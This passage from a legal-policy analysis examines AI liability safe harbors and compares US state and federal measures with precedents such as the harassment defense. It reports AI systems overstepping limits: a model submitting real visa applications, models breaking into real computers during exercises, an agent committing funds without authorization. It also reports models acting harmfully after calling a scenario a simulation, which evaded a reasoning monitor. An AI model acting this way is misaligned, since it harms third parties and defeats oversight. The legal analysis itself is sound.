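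The study closest to the guidelines came from Marie McKendall, Beverly DeMarr and Catherine Jones-Rikkers in 2002. They compared companies' compliance programs with their violations of federal workplace safety law over time. They measured every element the guidelines recommended except the appointment of a specific person to run the program. The programs had no effect on the overall number of violations. Among the other factors they examined, only financial performance mattered, and declining profits were associated with more violations.

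Their one robust finding was that companies with more of these program elements had more willful and repeat violations. Managers are more likely to know about such violations than about accidental ones, so McKendall and her coauthors suspected that some companies had the programs for show. But companies may also have built up their programs after inspectors caught them, or dangerous work may have led to both more violations and more elaborate programs. Comparing companies over time only partly rules out these explanations. The result is good evidence that having the recommended program did not make a company safe, and weaker evidence that companies with elaborate programs were acting in bad faith.

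Krawiec concluded that courts deter too little misconduct when they reward the outward signs of a good program. She added that honest companies will spend money on formal structures they may not need, because going without them is risky when an employee eventually breaks the law. That cost is easy to overlook because these companies never appear in a court case. Krawiec accepted that most managers are probably sincere. Her evidence predates the stricter 2004 rules, which made training compulsory and required companies to promote an ethical culture.

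Experience with corporate crime shows that a demanding definition of reasonable care does little by itself. The sentencing guidelines' definition is one of the most thorough in American law, but judges have rarely granted the discount. Whether companies respond with real care depends largely on prosecutors, whose assessments are mostly not public.

### Medicine: guidelines that miss the dispute

A medical safe harbor gives doctors who follow an approved clinical guideline protection against malpractice claims. Reformers have promoted the idea since the 1980s, hoping to reduce defensive medicine (tests and treatments that doctors order mainly to avoid being sued) and to encourage doctors to use guidelines based on good evidence. Maine tried a version in the 1990s, but doctors almost never invoked it. A review by MedPAC (2010), which advises Congress on Medicare, still listed the idea among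 the less tested reforms.

Oregon studied the likely effects of a safe harbor before adopting anything. With a federal planning grant, Kachalia and colleagues (2014), in *Greatest impact of safe harbor rule may be to improve patient safety*, examined closed malpractice claims dating from 2002 to 2009 to estimate how a hypothetical safe harbor would have changed the outcomes. The outcome would have changed in the doctor's favor about 1% of the time, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Medical Malpractice Safe Harbor*.

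KevinMD (2014), a physicians' website, gave the underlying counts. Three claims would have changed in the doctor's favor, and 14 would probably have gone against doctors who had not followed a guideline. In 41 cases, the patient would have avoided harm if the doctor had followed one. The site put the total at 970 claims. Three claims would then be 0.3%, so the 1% presumably refers to a smaller group, though both shares are small.

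Guidelines seldom address the issues in malpractice cases, such as whether a surgeon's hand slipped or whether anyone read the test result. A guideline for treating chest pain does not help a doctor who failed to notice that the patient had it. The more hopeful finding is also limited, because 41 is the most patients that perfect adherence to guidelines could have spared harm among these claims, and a legal reward would not produce perfect adherence. But closed claims leave out patients who never sued, some of whom would also have been spared if doctors had followed guidelines more often.

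The best evidence that a legal standard can change behavior comes from a different reform. American courts traditionally judged a doctor against the custom of doctors in the same locality, but over several decades many states switched to a national standard. Because states switched at different times, the legal scholar and economist Michael Frakes was able to test in a 2013 study whether treatment changed when the law did. He looked at how far each state's use of treatments and procedures, such as cesarean delivery, differed from the national rate.

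After a state adopted the national standard, the gap between its treatment rates and the national rates shrank by 30% to 50%. The Center for American Progress cites this result in its case for medical safe harbors. If doctors in one state delivered 30% of babies by cesarean when the national figure was 20%, Frakes's estimate implies that the state's rate would fall to between 25% and 27%. In a state with unusually few cesareans, the rate would rise. A general trend toward more treatment could not easily explain both changes.

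This is the strongest evidence in any of the four fields that firms or professionals will follow a clear legal standard. It comes from a natural comparison between states and measures how doctors treated patients rather than what they wrote in a policy. But Frakes found no matching change in patients' health. Doctors had moved toward the national average, which was not necessarily better than their earlier practice.

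In later work with the physician and economist Anupam Jena, Frakes found signs that the quality of care improved when the new standard demanded more than local custom had, but quality did not seem to worsen when it demanded less. A 2014 column in Insurance Journal argued from their study that a guideline safe harbor might have an even bigger effect, because decision-support software would make it easy for doctors to follow guidelines and to prove that they had.

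That argument is plausible for the decisions guidelines cover, such as whether to perform a cesarean at all, but the Oregon claims suggest that many injuries have other causes. The lesson from medicine is that people will follow a clear standard, and that the benefit depends on whether the standard is good and covers the conduct that causes harm.

### Environmental law: leniency for firms that report themselves

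Since 1995, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered leniency to firms that find, report and correct their own violations. An EPA civil penalty generally has two parts. One recovers the money the firm saved by breaking the rules, and the other is a punishment based on how serious the violation was. A firm that meets all the conditions for leniency does not pay the second part. If it meets every condition except finding the violation through an audit or other systematic checks, the EPA reduces the second part by 75%.

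Under the version the EPA has used since 2000, the firm must report a violation within 21 days of discovering it, usually correct it within 60 days, and take steps to stop it from happening again. The policy does not cover violations that caused serious actual harm or firms that recently committed the same violation at the same site. The EPA can still demand the money the firm saved by breaking the rules, so even a firm that reports itself should not profit from the violation.

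*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that firms that disclosed violations and committed to self-policing went on to comply better with the rules and perform better environmentally. Regulators shifted their enforcement effort from these firms toward others, which seems to have been reasonable.

In an earlier version of the study, from 2008, Toffel and Short found that facilities that committed to police themselves had, on average, fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. But when they divided the facilities by past compliance, they found strong evidence of improvement among those with clean records and none among those with worse records. Regulators reduced their scrutiny only of the facilities with clean records, so they apparently did not trust every disclosure.

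The improvement is less certain than it looks. The firms chose to report, so, as with harassment programs, they may have improved even without the policy. Inspectors also find fewer violations when they visit less often. The figures on toxic releases partly avoid this problem, although facilities generally report such releases themselves.

Firms used the policy more often to disclose breaches of reporting requirements than more serious violations such as excess emissions, and large companies used it more than small ones. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico argued in 2004 that firms do not report significant violations because the policy is a bad deal for them. That makes sense if a violation saved a firm a lot of money, since the firm would have to hand over the savings from something inspectors might never have found.

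Researchers disagree about whether the threat of inspection gets firms to report their own violations. In a separate study, Short and Toffel concluded that regulators have to spend heavily on enforcement to persuade firms to take part. Another analysis of the EPA's policy found no sign that inspections and enforcement actions made firms more likely to use it. If Short and Toffel are right, a regulator cannot save money by replacing inspections with leniency, because firms would stop reporting.

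The main lesson from environmental law is that a firm's disclosures can be a useful sign of real care, at least when the regulator knows the firm's history and can inspect the firm.

### How the four compare

| | Required conduct | How easy it is to measure | Who checked | Whether outcomes improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Written program that follows a recognized framework | Mixed: specific controls are easy to test, "reasonable" conformity is not | A court, after a breach | Unclear |
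| Corporate crime | Effective compliance program | Hard, because much of it concerns culture and effort | Prosecutors and judges, after a crime | No reduction in violations in three early studies |
| Medicine | Treatment that follows a guideline or legal standard | Fairly easy where a guideline applies, because hospitals record treatment | A court, after an injury | Treatment moved toward the standard, with little sign of better health on average |
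| Environment | Finding, reporting and correcting violations | Fairly easy, because regulators can inspect and many releases are on record | A regulator, soon after the firm reports | Yes for firms with clean records, no clear change for others |

In this table, the fields where researchers saw change are the ones where conduct is easier to measure. Doctors' treatment decisions and factories' toxic releases both appear in records that can be compared across many places, and both changed. Corporate compliance programs are much harder to observe, and the early studies found no benefit. The harassment defense most resembles the corporate crime example, since courts looked mostly at policies and procedures, and researchers found little improvement from the most common ones.

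Part of this pattern may exist only because researchers can detect improvement more easily where conduct is easy to measure. A compliance program that prevented some frauds could therefore appear to have had no effect. The four rules also differ in whether participation was voluntary. Frakes studied a change in the standard that applied to every doctor in a state, while companies chose whether to adopt a compliance program or use the EPA's policy. The medical reform therefore reached doctors who would never have volunteered, whereas a safe harbor attracts the firms most willing to meet its conditions.

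The timing of the check also differed. In cybersecurity and medicine, nobody examines the firm's or doctor's conduct until someone has been hurt and sues, and by then the firm or doctor has a strong incentive to present the records favorably. A firm that uses the EPA's policy has to disclose a specific violation within three weeks of discovering it and then correct it, so paperwork alone is not enough.

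## Which AI laws and bills already offer one?

As of December 2026, two states, Texas and Utah, had laws in force that protect AI firms that take safety steps, but neither law stops an injured person from suing for negligence. Colorado passed a more detailed version in 2024 but has since replaced it with a law that has no reasonable-care protection. Two bills, one in Illinois and one in the US Senate, would go much further by blocking claims by injured people, mostly in return for companies publishing documents. The White House has also urged federal regulators to be lenient with companies that report incidents.

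### Colorado: a presumption and a defense, now replaced

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), known as the Colorado AI Act, required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect consumers from foreseeable, unlawful discrimination by AI systems based on age, race, disability or another protected trait. It covered systems that play a substantial part in important decisions, including hiring, lending, housing, insurance and health care.

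An employer that used such a system to score job applicants would have had to run a risk management program and assess the system's impact every year, and again within 90 days of any substantial change. It would also have had to tell applicants about the system and give rejected applicants the reasons and a chance to appeal. The system's developer would have had to give the employer documentation of the training data, testing and known limitations. If the developer discovered that its system had caused discrimination, it would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every deployer it knew of.

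A firm that did these things would get a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care. The wording was circular, because to get the presumption the firm had to comply with the whole section, which itself required reasonable care. A court would probably have looked only at the listed steps. The presumption would then have turned an open-ended duty into something close to a checklist, though the attorney general could still have tried to prove that the firm had been careless.

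The act also gave firms an affirmative defense if they found and cured their own violations. The firm had to discover the violation through user feedback it had encouraged, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) or an internal review. It also had to comply otherwise with a recognized risk management framework, such as the one published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For example, an employer could have escaped a penalty if its own review showed that its hiring system marked down applicants over 50 and it corrected the scoring.

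Of all the AI measures, this defense is closest to the employer's half of the harassment defense, because it required both a prevention program and a correction. It set no deadline for the correction, but it also didn't depend on how quickly the victim complained.

Neither protection would have helped the employer if a rejected applicant had sued under ordinary discrimination law. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, and the presumption and the defense applied only in cases the attorney general brought.

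The act was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators later delayed it to June 30, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27 while a legal challenge continued. On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that takes effect on January 1, 2027, so on paper the 2024 act remained in force for the second half of 2026. Because enforcement was blocked, the 2024 act's presumption and defense have probably never helped anyone.

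Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops the duty of reasonable care and the protections that went with it. From January, employers will have to tell applicants that they use an AI system and, within 30 days of a rejection, explain the system's role in plain language. They must also offer a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". Developers must give deployers instructions and a list of known risks. Complying with the act is no defense under any other law.

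The new act still gives firms a chance to fix violations. If the attorney general thinks a violation can be fixed, the firm gets a notice and 60 days to fix it before any lawsuit. The attorney general can skip the notice for knowing or repeated violations.

The cure period should also produce a public count, which the harassment defense has lacked. Each January from 2028, the attorney general must report how many cure periods the office offered and how many firms failed to use them. The reporting rule expires with the cure period at the start of 2030, so the public may get only two reports.

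Developers get a separate protection that does not depend on whether they took reasonable care. In a discrimination suit over a decision the system influenced, the developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the system as the developer intended, marketed or configured it. If a landlord repurposed the hiring system to screen tenants, the landlord would be liable for any resulting discrimination. Developers and deployers cannot use a contract to shift liability for their own part in the discrimination to someone else.

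Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a pending lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay the new act.

### Texas: protection without a duty

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, gives every defendant a rebuttable presumption that it "used reasonable care as required under this chapter". But the chapter never requires reasonable care. The phrase is probably left over from an earlier bill that did.

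The act mainly prohibits developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to encourage suicide, violence or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. An unequal effect on a protected group does not by itself prove intent. If a developer released a chatbot after hardly any testing and it encouraged a user to harm himself, the developer probably would not have broken the Texas law, because the law requires intent, not just carelessness.

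Texas's presumption also has no conditions, whereas Colorado required a firm to complete the listed steps to earn one. A Texas firm with no safety program gets the same presumption as a firm with an excellent one, so the presumption gives neither firm a reason to take more care.

Another clause protects a defendant that discovers its violation through feedback from someone who believes a violation has occurred, testing, following state agency guidelines, or an internal review. Only the internal review also requires substantial compliance with NIST's guidance on generative AI or a similar framework. The clause resembles Colorado's defense but doesn't require the defendant to cure the violation. Read literally, it would let a firm test its system, find a violation, do nothing about it and escape liability.

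A court might refuse to read the clause that way. The legislature told courts to interpret the law broadly to protect people from foreseeable risks, and another provision makes a firm liable for a violation it does not cure. The clause also fits poorly with rules about intent, because a firm can hardly discover its own intentions by testing. It makes more sense for a large company whose compliance staff find out what one product team has been doing, which is the situation Arlen and Kraakman had in mind when they argued for rewarding firms that monitor themselves.

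Before suing, the Texas attorney general must give the firm 60 days to cure the violation. To avoid the suit, the firm must fix the problem, document how it did so and change its internal policies to prevent a repeat. Unlike Colorado's new act, the Texas act allows this chance to cure even for knowing violations, and most of its prohibitions apply only to people who acted on purpose.

The penalties are small for a large developer. A firm pays $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation it doesn't cure and $80,000 to $200,000 for an incurable one. A continuing violation costs up to $40,000 a day, or at most $1.2 million over 30 days. Private individuals cannot sue under the act, though they can complain to the attorney general online.

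Texas also created a regulatory sandbox, in which a firm can test an AI system for up to 36 months without the licenses it would otherwise need. The state will not prosecute or fine a participant for breaking rules the state has waived. To join, a firm must describe its plan for limiting harm. It must then report every quarter on the system's performance, risks and user feedback, so officials get information before anyone is hurt. The sandbox does not waive the law's prohibitions on manipulation and discrimination. It protects firms only from action by the attorney general and state agencies, so a person injured in a test could still sue.

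### Utah: a firm must follow its own policy

The Utah Legislature's *H.B. 452* (2025) regulates chatbots that offer something like therapy. Under the Utah Code's *Mental health chatbots*, the supplier of such a chatbot has an affirmative defense if it wrote a safety policy, filed it with the state's professional licensing division and was complying with all of it at the time of the alleged violation. To qualify, the supplier must also keep records of the models and training data it used and its continuing safety work.

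The policy must describe 15 procedures. One is testing the chatbot before release and regularly afterward to ensure that it poses no greater risk to a user than a licensed therapist would. Licensed therapists must help develop and review the chatbot. The supplier must also have a way for users to report harmful conversations, and a protocol for responding in real time when someone is in immediate physical danger.

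These conditions are harder than most to satisfy with paperwork. The supplier must file its policy with the state in advance, so it cannot write a better one after someone is hurt. It must also comply fully. If the policy promises that a therapist will review a sample of conversations every month, and nobody did the review in the month of the alleged violation, the supplier loses the defense.

That strictness encourages vague policies, because a supplier that promises monthly reviews takes more legal risk than one that promises reviews "at appropriate intervals". The statute limits this by listing the subjects a policy must cover, but it doesn't require the licensing division to approve the policy or judge whether its promises are adequate.

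The defense is also narrow. It applies only to actions alleging unlawful or unprofessional conduct under the state's licensing law, such as a claim that the chatbot is practicing therapy without a license. A parent who brought a negligence suit like the one in *Garcia* would not face this defense. In that suit, the supplier could still present its filed policy as evidence of care, and the parent could present any departure from it as evidence of carelessness.

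Utah has another safe harbor that depends entirely on disclosure. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025), it covers a firm whose generative AI clearly identifies itself as AI at the start of a consumer transaction or regulated service, or throughout the conversation. Disclosure is a sensible condition here because the risk is that people will mistake the AI for a human.

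### Illinois: immunity for the largest harms

Illinois's *SB3444* (2026) would protect developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, from liability for "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or losses of at least $1 billion. A developer qualifies if it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and has published a safety and security protocol and a transparency report on its website. OpenAI has supported the bill and Anthropic has opposed it. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced it on February 4, 2026, and the Senate referred it to its Assignments Committee the same day.

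The bill would change the law most for developers that are careless but not reckless. Suppose a $3 million test would cut the chance of a $1 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The test would prevent $5 million in expected harm, so under the Learned Hand formula, skipping it is negligent. Under the bill, a developer that skipped the test and published its documents would owe nothing unless the victims could show that it knew of a serious risk and disregarded it.

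Because of the threshold, a negligent developer could also owe $900 million for a disaster just below the line and nothing for one above it. This is odd because the law usually requires more care as the possible harm grows.

Defenders of the bill could reply that liability does little to deter disasters too large for any company to pay for, and that outsiders could at least learn from published protocols what the developer is doing. Shavell's work on firms that cannot pay supports the first point, but the largest AI companies could pay much of a $1 billion judgment. Publication might have some effect through the recklessness exception. If a developer announced that it would not release a model that failed a certain test, and then released one, the protocol would be strong evidence against the developer. As in Utah, though, that gives the developer a reason to write a vague protocol.

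A developer could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the European Union's safety and security requirements, or by signing a suitable agreement with a federal agency. The European route looks more demanding, because the EU's rules for the most powerful models require developers to evaluate the models and reduce serious risks as well as publish information. But the large American developers already have to follow those rules to sell in Europe, so qualifying this way would take them little extra work. The bill would stop applying if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

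### The RISE Act: immunity for errors in professional use

Senator Lummis's bill, which would give developers immunity when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their products, has been before the Senate Commerce Committee since June 2025. It was written to take effect on December 1, 2025, but Congress had not enacted it by then.

Under the U.S. Senate bill, the required model card must describe the product's data, testing, limitations and safeguards at least as rigorously as "industry peers" do. This might push a developer with unusually thin documents to improve. But if every developer tests and reports poorly, they can all meet the standard, which is the problem Hand described in *The T.J. Hooper*. The bill also lets a developer black out parts of the instructions that shape its product, but only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and the developer must give a written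 reason each time.

The bill's 30-day deadline for responding to a newly discovered failure covers only the documents, so the developer does not have to fix the product. If a diagnostic system turned out to misread scans of small children, the developer could add a warning and keep selling the system. The warning would help, because a radiologist who read it could check those scans by hand. Continuing to sell a product with a known dangerous fault might also count as recklessness, which would end the immunity.

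The bill leaves the professional liable because, according to its findings, professionals already have a duty to understand the tools they use and need clear information from developers to do that. This argument is reasonable for errors a competent doctor could catch, but weaker where the doctor relies on the system because it notices things that doctors miss. Only the developer can then reduce the risk, and the bill would remove much of the developer's legal reason to do so. Injured patients could not sue the developer under state law instead, because the immunity would override those claims.

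### The Senate draft: a duty of care and federal preemption

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a September 2026 Reuters report on a bill being negotiated by Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chairman Ted Cruz, and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The senators disagreed about who should run the safety tests and had published no text by mid-September.

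A duty of care creates liability, so the draft is not a safe harbor in itself. But it would also preempt, or override, state AI laws, which could make it one. If it preempted only statutes like those of Colorado and Texas, people injured by an AI system could still bring negligence claims in state court. If it also preempted negligence claims and gave injured people no right to sue under federal law, developers would be immune from private suits however careless they were, and would answer only to the federal government. The reported terms don't make clear whether negligence claims would be preempted, which matters more to victims than how the duty is worded.

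The bill could also create a safe harbor in practice if officials tested and approved models before release. A developer with that approval would show it to a jury. Judges have readily deferred to employers' own policies, so they might defer even more to a federal agency's judgment.

### The White House: leniency for companies that report

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an incident that Anthropic disclosed. One of its models was practicing on a copy of a government form when it found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump had set up to deal with advanced AI, then said in October 2026 that developers must disclose such incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy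 any harm.

On November 12 the task force changed its approach and urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), relaying a summary by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes at least 12 months of flexibility for companies that report in good faith. Officials feared that the existing standards for taking action were outdated and discouraged companies from sharing information, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on the website of Emergent, a software company.

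The accounts differ on who benefits. Emergent describes a policy for AI companies that report critical incidents, whereas the think tank's summary describes one for companies hit by AI-driven cyberattacks, such as a bank or a power utility. Both could be partly right, because the meeting covered standards for AI developers as well as attacks on banking, energy and emergency services, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). A White House memo of December 7 supports the think tank's version. It asks companies in sectors such as power, water, health and transportation to share information about cyber threats, according to The News International's *White House sends urgent message to private sector* (2026). If that version is correct, a developer whose own model misbehaves may get no protection.

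In either version, the recommendation affects only regulators and does not bind courts. Each agency decides how far to follow it. The Federal Trade Commission's response matters most to AI developers, because the agency had already signaled possible legal action over the safety of their products. Its chairman attended the November meeting. A separate law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, protects companies from lawsuits over certain threat information they share, but was close to expiring. Geller (2026) notes in *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* that its expiry could leave the government knowing even less about the threats.

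The nearest precedent is the EPA's policy for firms that report their own violations, which is stricter than the White House's terms so far. The EPA sets deadlines for both reporting and correcting a violation. The published accounts of the White House recommendation mention voluntary reporting and good faith, but no duty to fix anything. The October statement did call for a quick remedy, and an agency could make that a condition of leniency.

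### The measures side by side

| Measure and status | Who gets protection | What the firm must do | Legal effect | Claims it affects | Duty to fix the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 act: court order against enforcement, replaced from January 2027 | Developers and deployers | Documents, risk program and impact assessments; for the defense, follow a recognized framework | Presumption of reasonable care; affirmative defense | Attorney general's only | Yes for the defense, with no deadline |
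| Colorado's 2026 act: starts January 2027 | Developers and deployers | Cure the violation after a notice | No lawsuit over a cured violation | Attorney general's only | Yes, within 60 days of the notice |
| Texas: in force since January 2026 | Developers and deployers | Nothing for the presumption; discover the violation for the defense | Presumption of reasonable care; bar on liability | Attorney general's only | 60 days after a notice, none stated for the defense |
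| Utah: in force | Suppliers of mental health chatbots | File a detailed policy, follow it and keep records | Affirmative defense | Licensing violations only | Partly, through protocols for responding to danger |
| Illinois SB 3444: introduced February 2026 | Frontier developers | Publish a safety protocol and a transparency report; avoid recklessness | Immunity | Claims over mass casualties or $1 billion losses | None in the official synopsis |
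| RISE Act: introduced June 2025 | Developers | Publish a model card and instructions; avoid recklessness | Immunity | Claims over errors in professional use | 30 days, for documents only |
| Senate draft: no text by mid-September 2026 | Possibly developers of the most advanced models, through preemption | Design products to prevent catastrophic risks | Duty of care; would override state AI laws | Depends on how far preemption reaches | Not reported |
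| White House recommendation: November 2026 | Companies that report incidents | Report voluntarily and in good faith | Leniency for at least 12 months | Federal regulators' only | None reported |

### More protection for less care

The strongest protections in the table have some of the easiest conditions. To get a defense against licensing charges in Utah, a supplier must test its chatbot, involve therapists and fully follow its own policy. Under the RISE Act or the Illinois bill, a developer could defeat a claim for a death by publishing documents and not acting recklessly.

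Much of this difference comes from what each measure does to existing law. Colorado and Texas created new duties and softened them with protections, so a firm that earned the protection was no better off against private lawsuits than before. Their legislators had a reason to make the conditions demanding, because the conditions were largely the point of the law. The RISE Act and the Illinois bill take away claims that injured people can already bring. Every extra condition makes that protection less attractive to the developers it is meant to help.

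Publishing documents can help a deployer choose a safer product if it can compare model cards, and a false statement in one could support a fraud claim. But except in cases of recklessness, a statute that accepts publication as sufficient would bring the acceptance rate for paperwork close to 100%, far above the 60% at which paperwork became the cheaper choice in the invented example.

Colorado's 2024 act fell between these extremes. An impact assessment is a document, but a firm cannot complete an honest one without examining its system. The act let the attorney general request records but did not otherwise say who would check whether an assessment was honest. California's SB 813 proposed that an independent expert examine a firm before it gets protection, but none of the measures in force requires this.

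### When the firm has to correct the problem

The 60-day cure periods in Texas and Colorado are the AI laws' closest equivalents to the harassment defense's requirement of prompt correction. But a cure period starts only when the attorney general sends a notice, whereas an employer is supposed to act when an employee complains.

A firm that expects a notice has little legal reason to look for violations early. Suppose it has a curable violation that would cost $1 million to fix, and the attorney general discovers one such violation in ten. If the firm waits, it has a 10% chance of having to pay for the fix within 60 days and is not fined either way, so waiting costs $100,000 on average. Colorado's exception for knowing violations makes waiting less attractive to a firm that has already found the problem, but it also gives firms a reason not to look.

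Colorado's 2024 defense gave firms a better incentive because it rewarded those that found their own violations. A deadline running from discovery would have made it stronger. The RISE Act has such a deadline, but it applies to the documents rather than the product.

### Who can still sue

None of the protections in force would defeat an ordinary negligence claim by an injured user. An employer that proves the harassment defense, by contrast, defeats the victim's own claim. In Texas, a developer that proves its testing uncovered a violation defeats the attorney general's case, but the victim can still pursue any claim that state tort law provides.

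This makes the state laws less dangerous to victims, but it also limits what we can learn from them. A large developer facing a possible verdict for a user's death will not change its testing much to avoid a $12,000 penalty. If Texas firms are no more careful in five years, that will be weak evidence of what a strong safe harbor would do.

The measures also divide responsibility differently between developers and deployers. Colorado's 2024 act required reasonable care from both. The RISE Act would protect the developer but leave the doctor or lawyer using its product exposed to liability. The Illinois bill would not affect claims against a company that deployed the model, so after a disaster that company might be the only defendant left, even though it may have had no way to inspect the model it bought. Other bills in Congress, including the AI LEAD Act, would instead make developers easier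 to sue.

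## How well does the harassment defense fit harm done by AI?

The harassment defense's requirement that a firm take reasonable care to prevent and promptly correct harm fits AI well. A firm can do both for an AI system, and the system's logs make both easier to check than they are for a human supervisor. The requirement that the victim unreasonably failed to complain has little relevance when the victim is a stranger who doesn't know what happened. The defense also assumes vicarious liability, which may not apply to AI systems. Legal scholars who compare AI systems to agents have drawn mostly on ordinary employer liability, so applying the harassment defense to AI is largely inference.

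### Is an AI system like an employee?

Much of the law asks what a wrongdoer intended, and AI programs have no intentions in the human sense. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, worry that firms could escape liability by using programs in place of people. They would treat the programs as agents of the people and companies that use them, and judge the results by objective standards such as reasonable care, so that replacing a person with a program does not lower a firm's duty. A firm could then be responsible for what a program does on its behalf, for training or supervising it badly, or for hosting it when a reasonable person would know that it may cause harm.

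Ayres and Balkin do not want employer-style liability for every harm done by AI. When a language model invents crimes and attributes them to a real person, they compare the model to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist, and would hold its designers liable if they were negligent. Because a careful designer would already avoid liability under that rule, a safe harbor would add little beyond certainty.

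Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, borrows more from employment law. In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship. If the agent were human, a court would ask whether the deal was part of the job. Yao would ask the same about the AI agent, and would use the interaction log to find where it left the task its user had authorized. For systems that drift away from anything the user approved, Yao turns to strict products liability and to the "frolic and detour" rule, under which an employer is not liable when an employee abandons work for purposes of his own.

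The harassment defense is often a poor fit for harm done by AI. Employers got the defense in 1998 because the Supreme Court regarded harassment as generally outside a supervisor's job. A delivery company has no such defense when its driver hits a cyclist on the way to a customer, however well it trained him. AI agents that do damage are often carrying out their assigned task too aggressively. In 2026, models made by Anthropic broke into real organizations' computers during security exercises, and Anthropic found that they "never deviated from attempting to solve the exercises they were given". If courts treated AI agents like employees, they might often hold the firm liable with no reasonable-care defense.

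The defense is also unavailable when harassment ends in an official act such as dismissal, because the supervisor has then used the company's own power. Many AI systems produce official acts, such as rejecting job applicants or turning down loans. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) examines *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a rejected applicant argues that Workday, a company whose software screens candidates, acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 a federal court in California provisionally let the case go forward on behalf of other applicants too. The alleged agent there is the software company, not the software. But if the harassment rule applied to a discriminatory rejection by an AI system, the employer could not avoid liability by showing that it had tested the system carefully.

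Critics of the employee analogy object that an AI system cannot commit a legal wrong. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, point out that the law treats it as property, which has no duties and cannot be a defendant. Vicarious liability makes an employer responsible for an employee's wrong, so it does not apply if the system cannot commit one. Mukherjee and Chang add that vicarious liability works poorly when the user cannot meaningfully supervise an autonomous system. They would instead use the system's observable features as evidence about the people behind it, treating its safety architecture as a proxy for their standard of care.

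Ayres and Balkin's objective standards largely answer the first objection, since a court can ask whether the program's conduct was reasonable without deciding what the program is. The objection about supervision is stronger for a person who uses an AI agent to book a flight than for a company that runs thousands of agents on its own computers. Firms should arguably face a stricter rule than employers do, because a human employee can lose his job or go to prison, which gives him his own reasons to behave. An AI system has no such reasons unless its developer builds in something like them, so preventing harm depends entirely on the firm's incentives.

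### Prevention and correction carry over

An employer can write a policy, train its supervisors and investigate complaints, but it cannot watch every conversation or test in advance how a supervisor will treat a subordinate. A firm that runs an AI system can come close to doing both. After the break-ins, Anthropic ran an automated scan of about 481 million transcripts of model activity, and a model reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Researchers also reran the models from chosen points in the incidents and changed the evidence they saw to find out what would have made them stop, a test that an employer cannot run on a supervisor.

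Replays also let a firm measure how well a correction worked. In a recreated exercise, Claude Mythos 5, the model with the worst record, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. After Wal-Mart retrained the assistant manager in *Hunt*, it had no such test and could only observe that Hunt reported no further incidents. The store manager also dismissed her complaint because no witness supported it, and a complete log would have solved that problem.

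AI therefore makes several questions about care easier for a court to answer, such as whether the firm kept logs, whether anyone reviewed them, how soon the firm acted after an alert, and whether the failure rate fell on the same test after the fix. It is harder to know whether the fix works outside the test. The newer models took harmful actions in the recreated exercise only after correctly stating that it was a simulation, so Anthropic was cautious about applying the 30% figure to the real world.

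Logs can also be misleading. One of Anthropic's monitoring tools reads a model's written reasoning for signs of recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it, too, treated the model's repeated statements that nothing was real as true. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download and run gets no logs from those copies and cannot patch them.

### Most victims cannot complain

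The Supreme Court wanted its 1998 rule to encourage "saving action by objecting employees", a phrase that FindLaw's *Sexual Harassment and Vicarious Liability after Faragher and Ellerth* quotes from the *Faragher* opinion. Smith, in *Letting the Master Answer*, reads the rule as strict liability with a contributory negligence defense, meaning that a victim's own carelessness can defeat her claim. On that reading, the half of the defense that concerns the employee's conduct makes sense only if the victim could have done something about the harm. Most harassed employees never report, even though they know who harassed them and where to complain. A person whose records an AI agent has copied may not know that there is anything to report, and an applicant rejected by a screening system may assume that other applicants were stronger.

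Users of companion chatbots are closer to employees. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) examined Replika, a chatbot that made unsolicited sexual advances to users, and found that their distress resembled that of people harassed online by other humans. These users knew what had happened and could report it to the company. A defendant would surely point out that they could also delete the app. That argument is weaker when the user has become dependent on the chatbot, as the mother in *Garcia* said her son had.

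For strangers, a legislature that copied the harassment defense would have to decide what to do with the victim's half, and the choice changes the whole rule:

- **Keep it as written.** The firm must prove that the victim unreasonably failed to complain. It can almost never prove this about a stranger, so the defense fails and the firm is in effect strictly liable.
- **Drop it.** Reasonable care is enough by itself, and the rule becomes ordinary negligence with the burden of proof on the firm. Harassment law already comes close to this when the harasser is a co-worker or, as Open Casebook notes, a customer.

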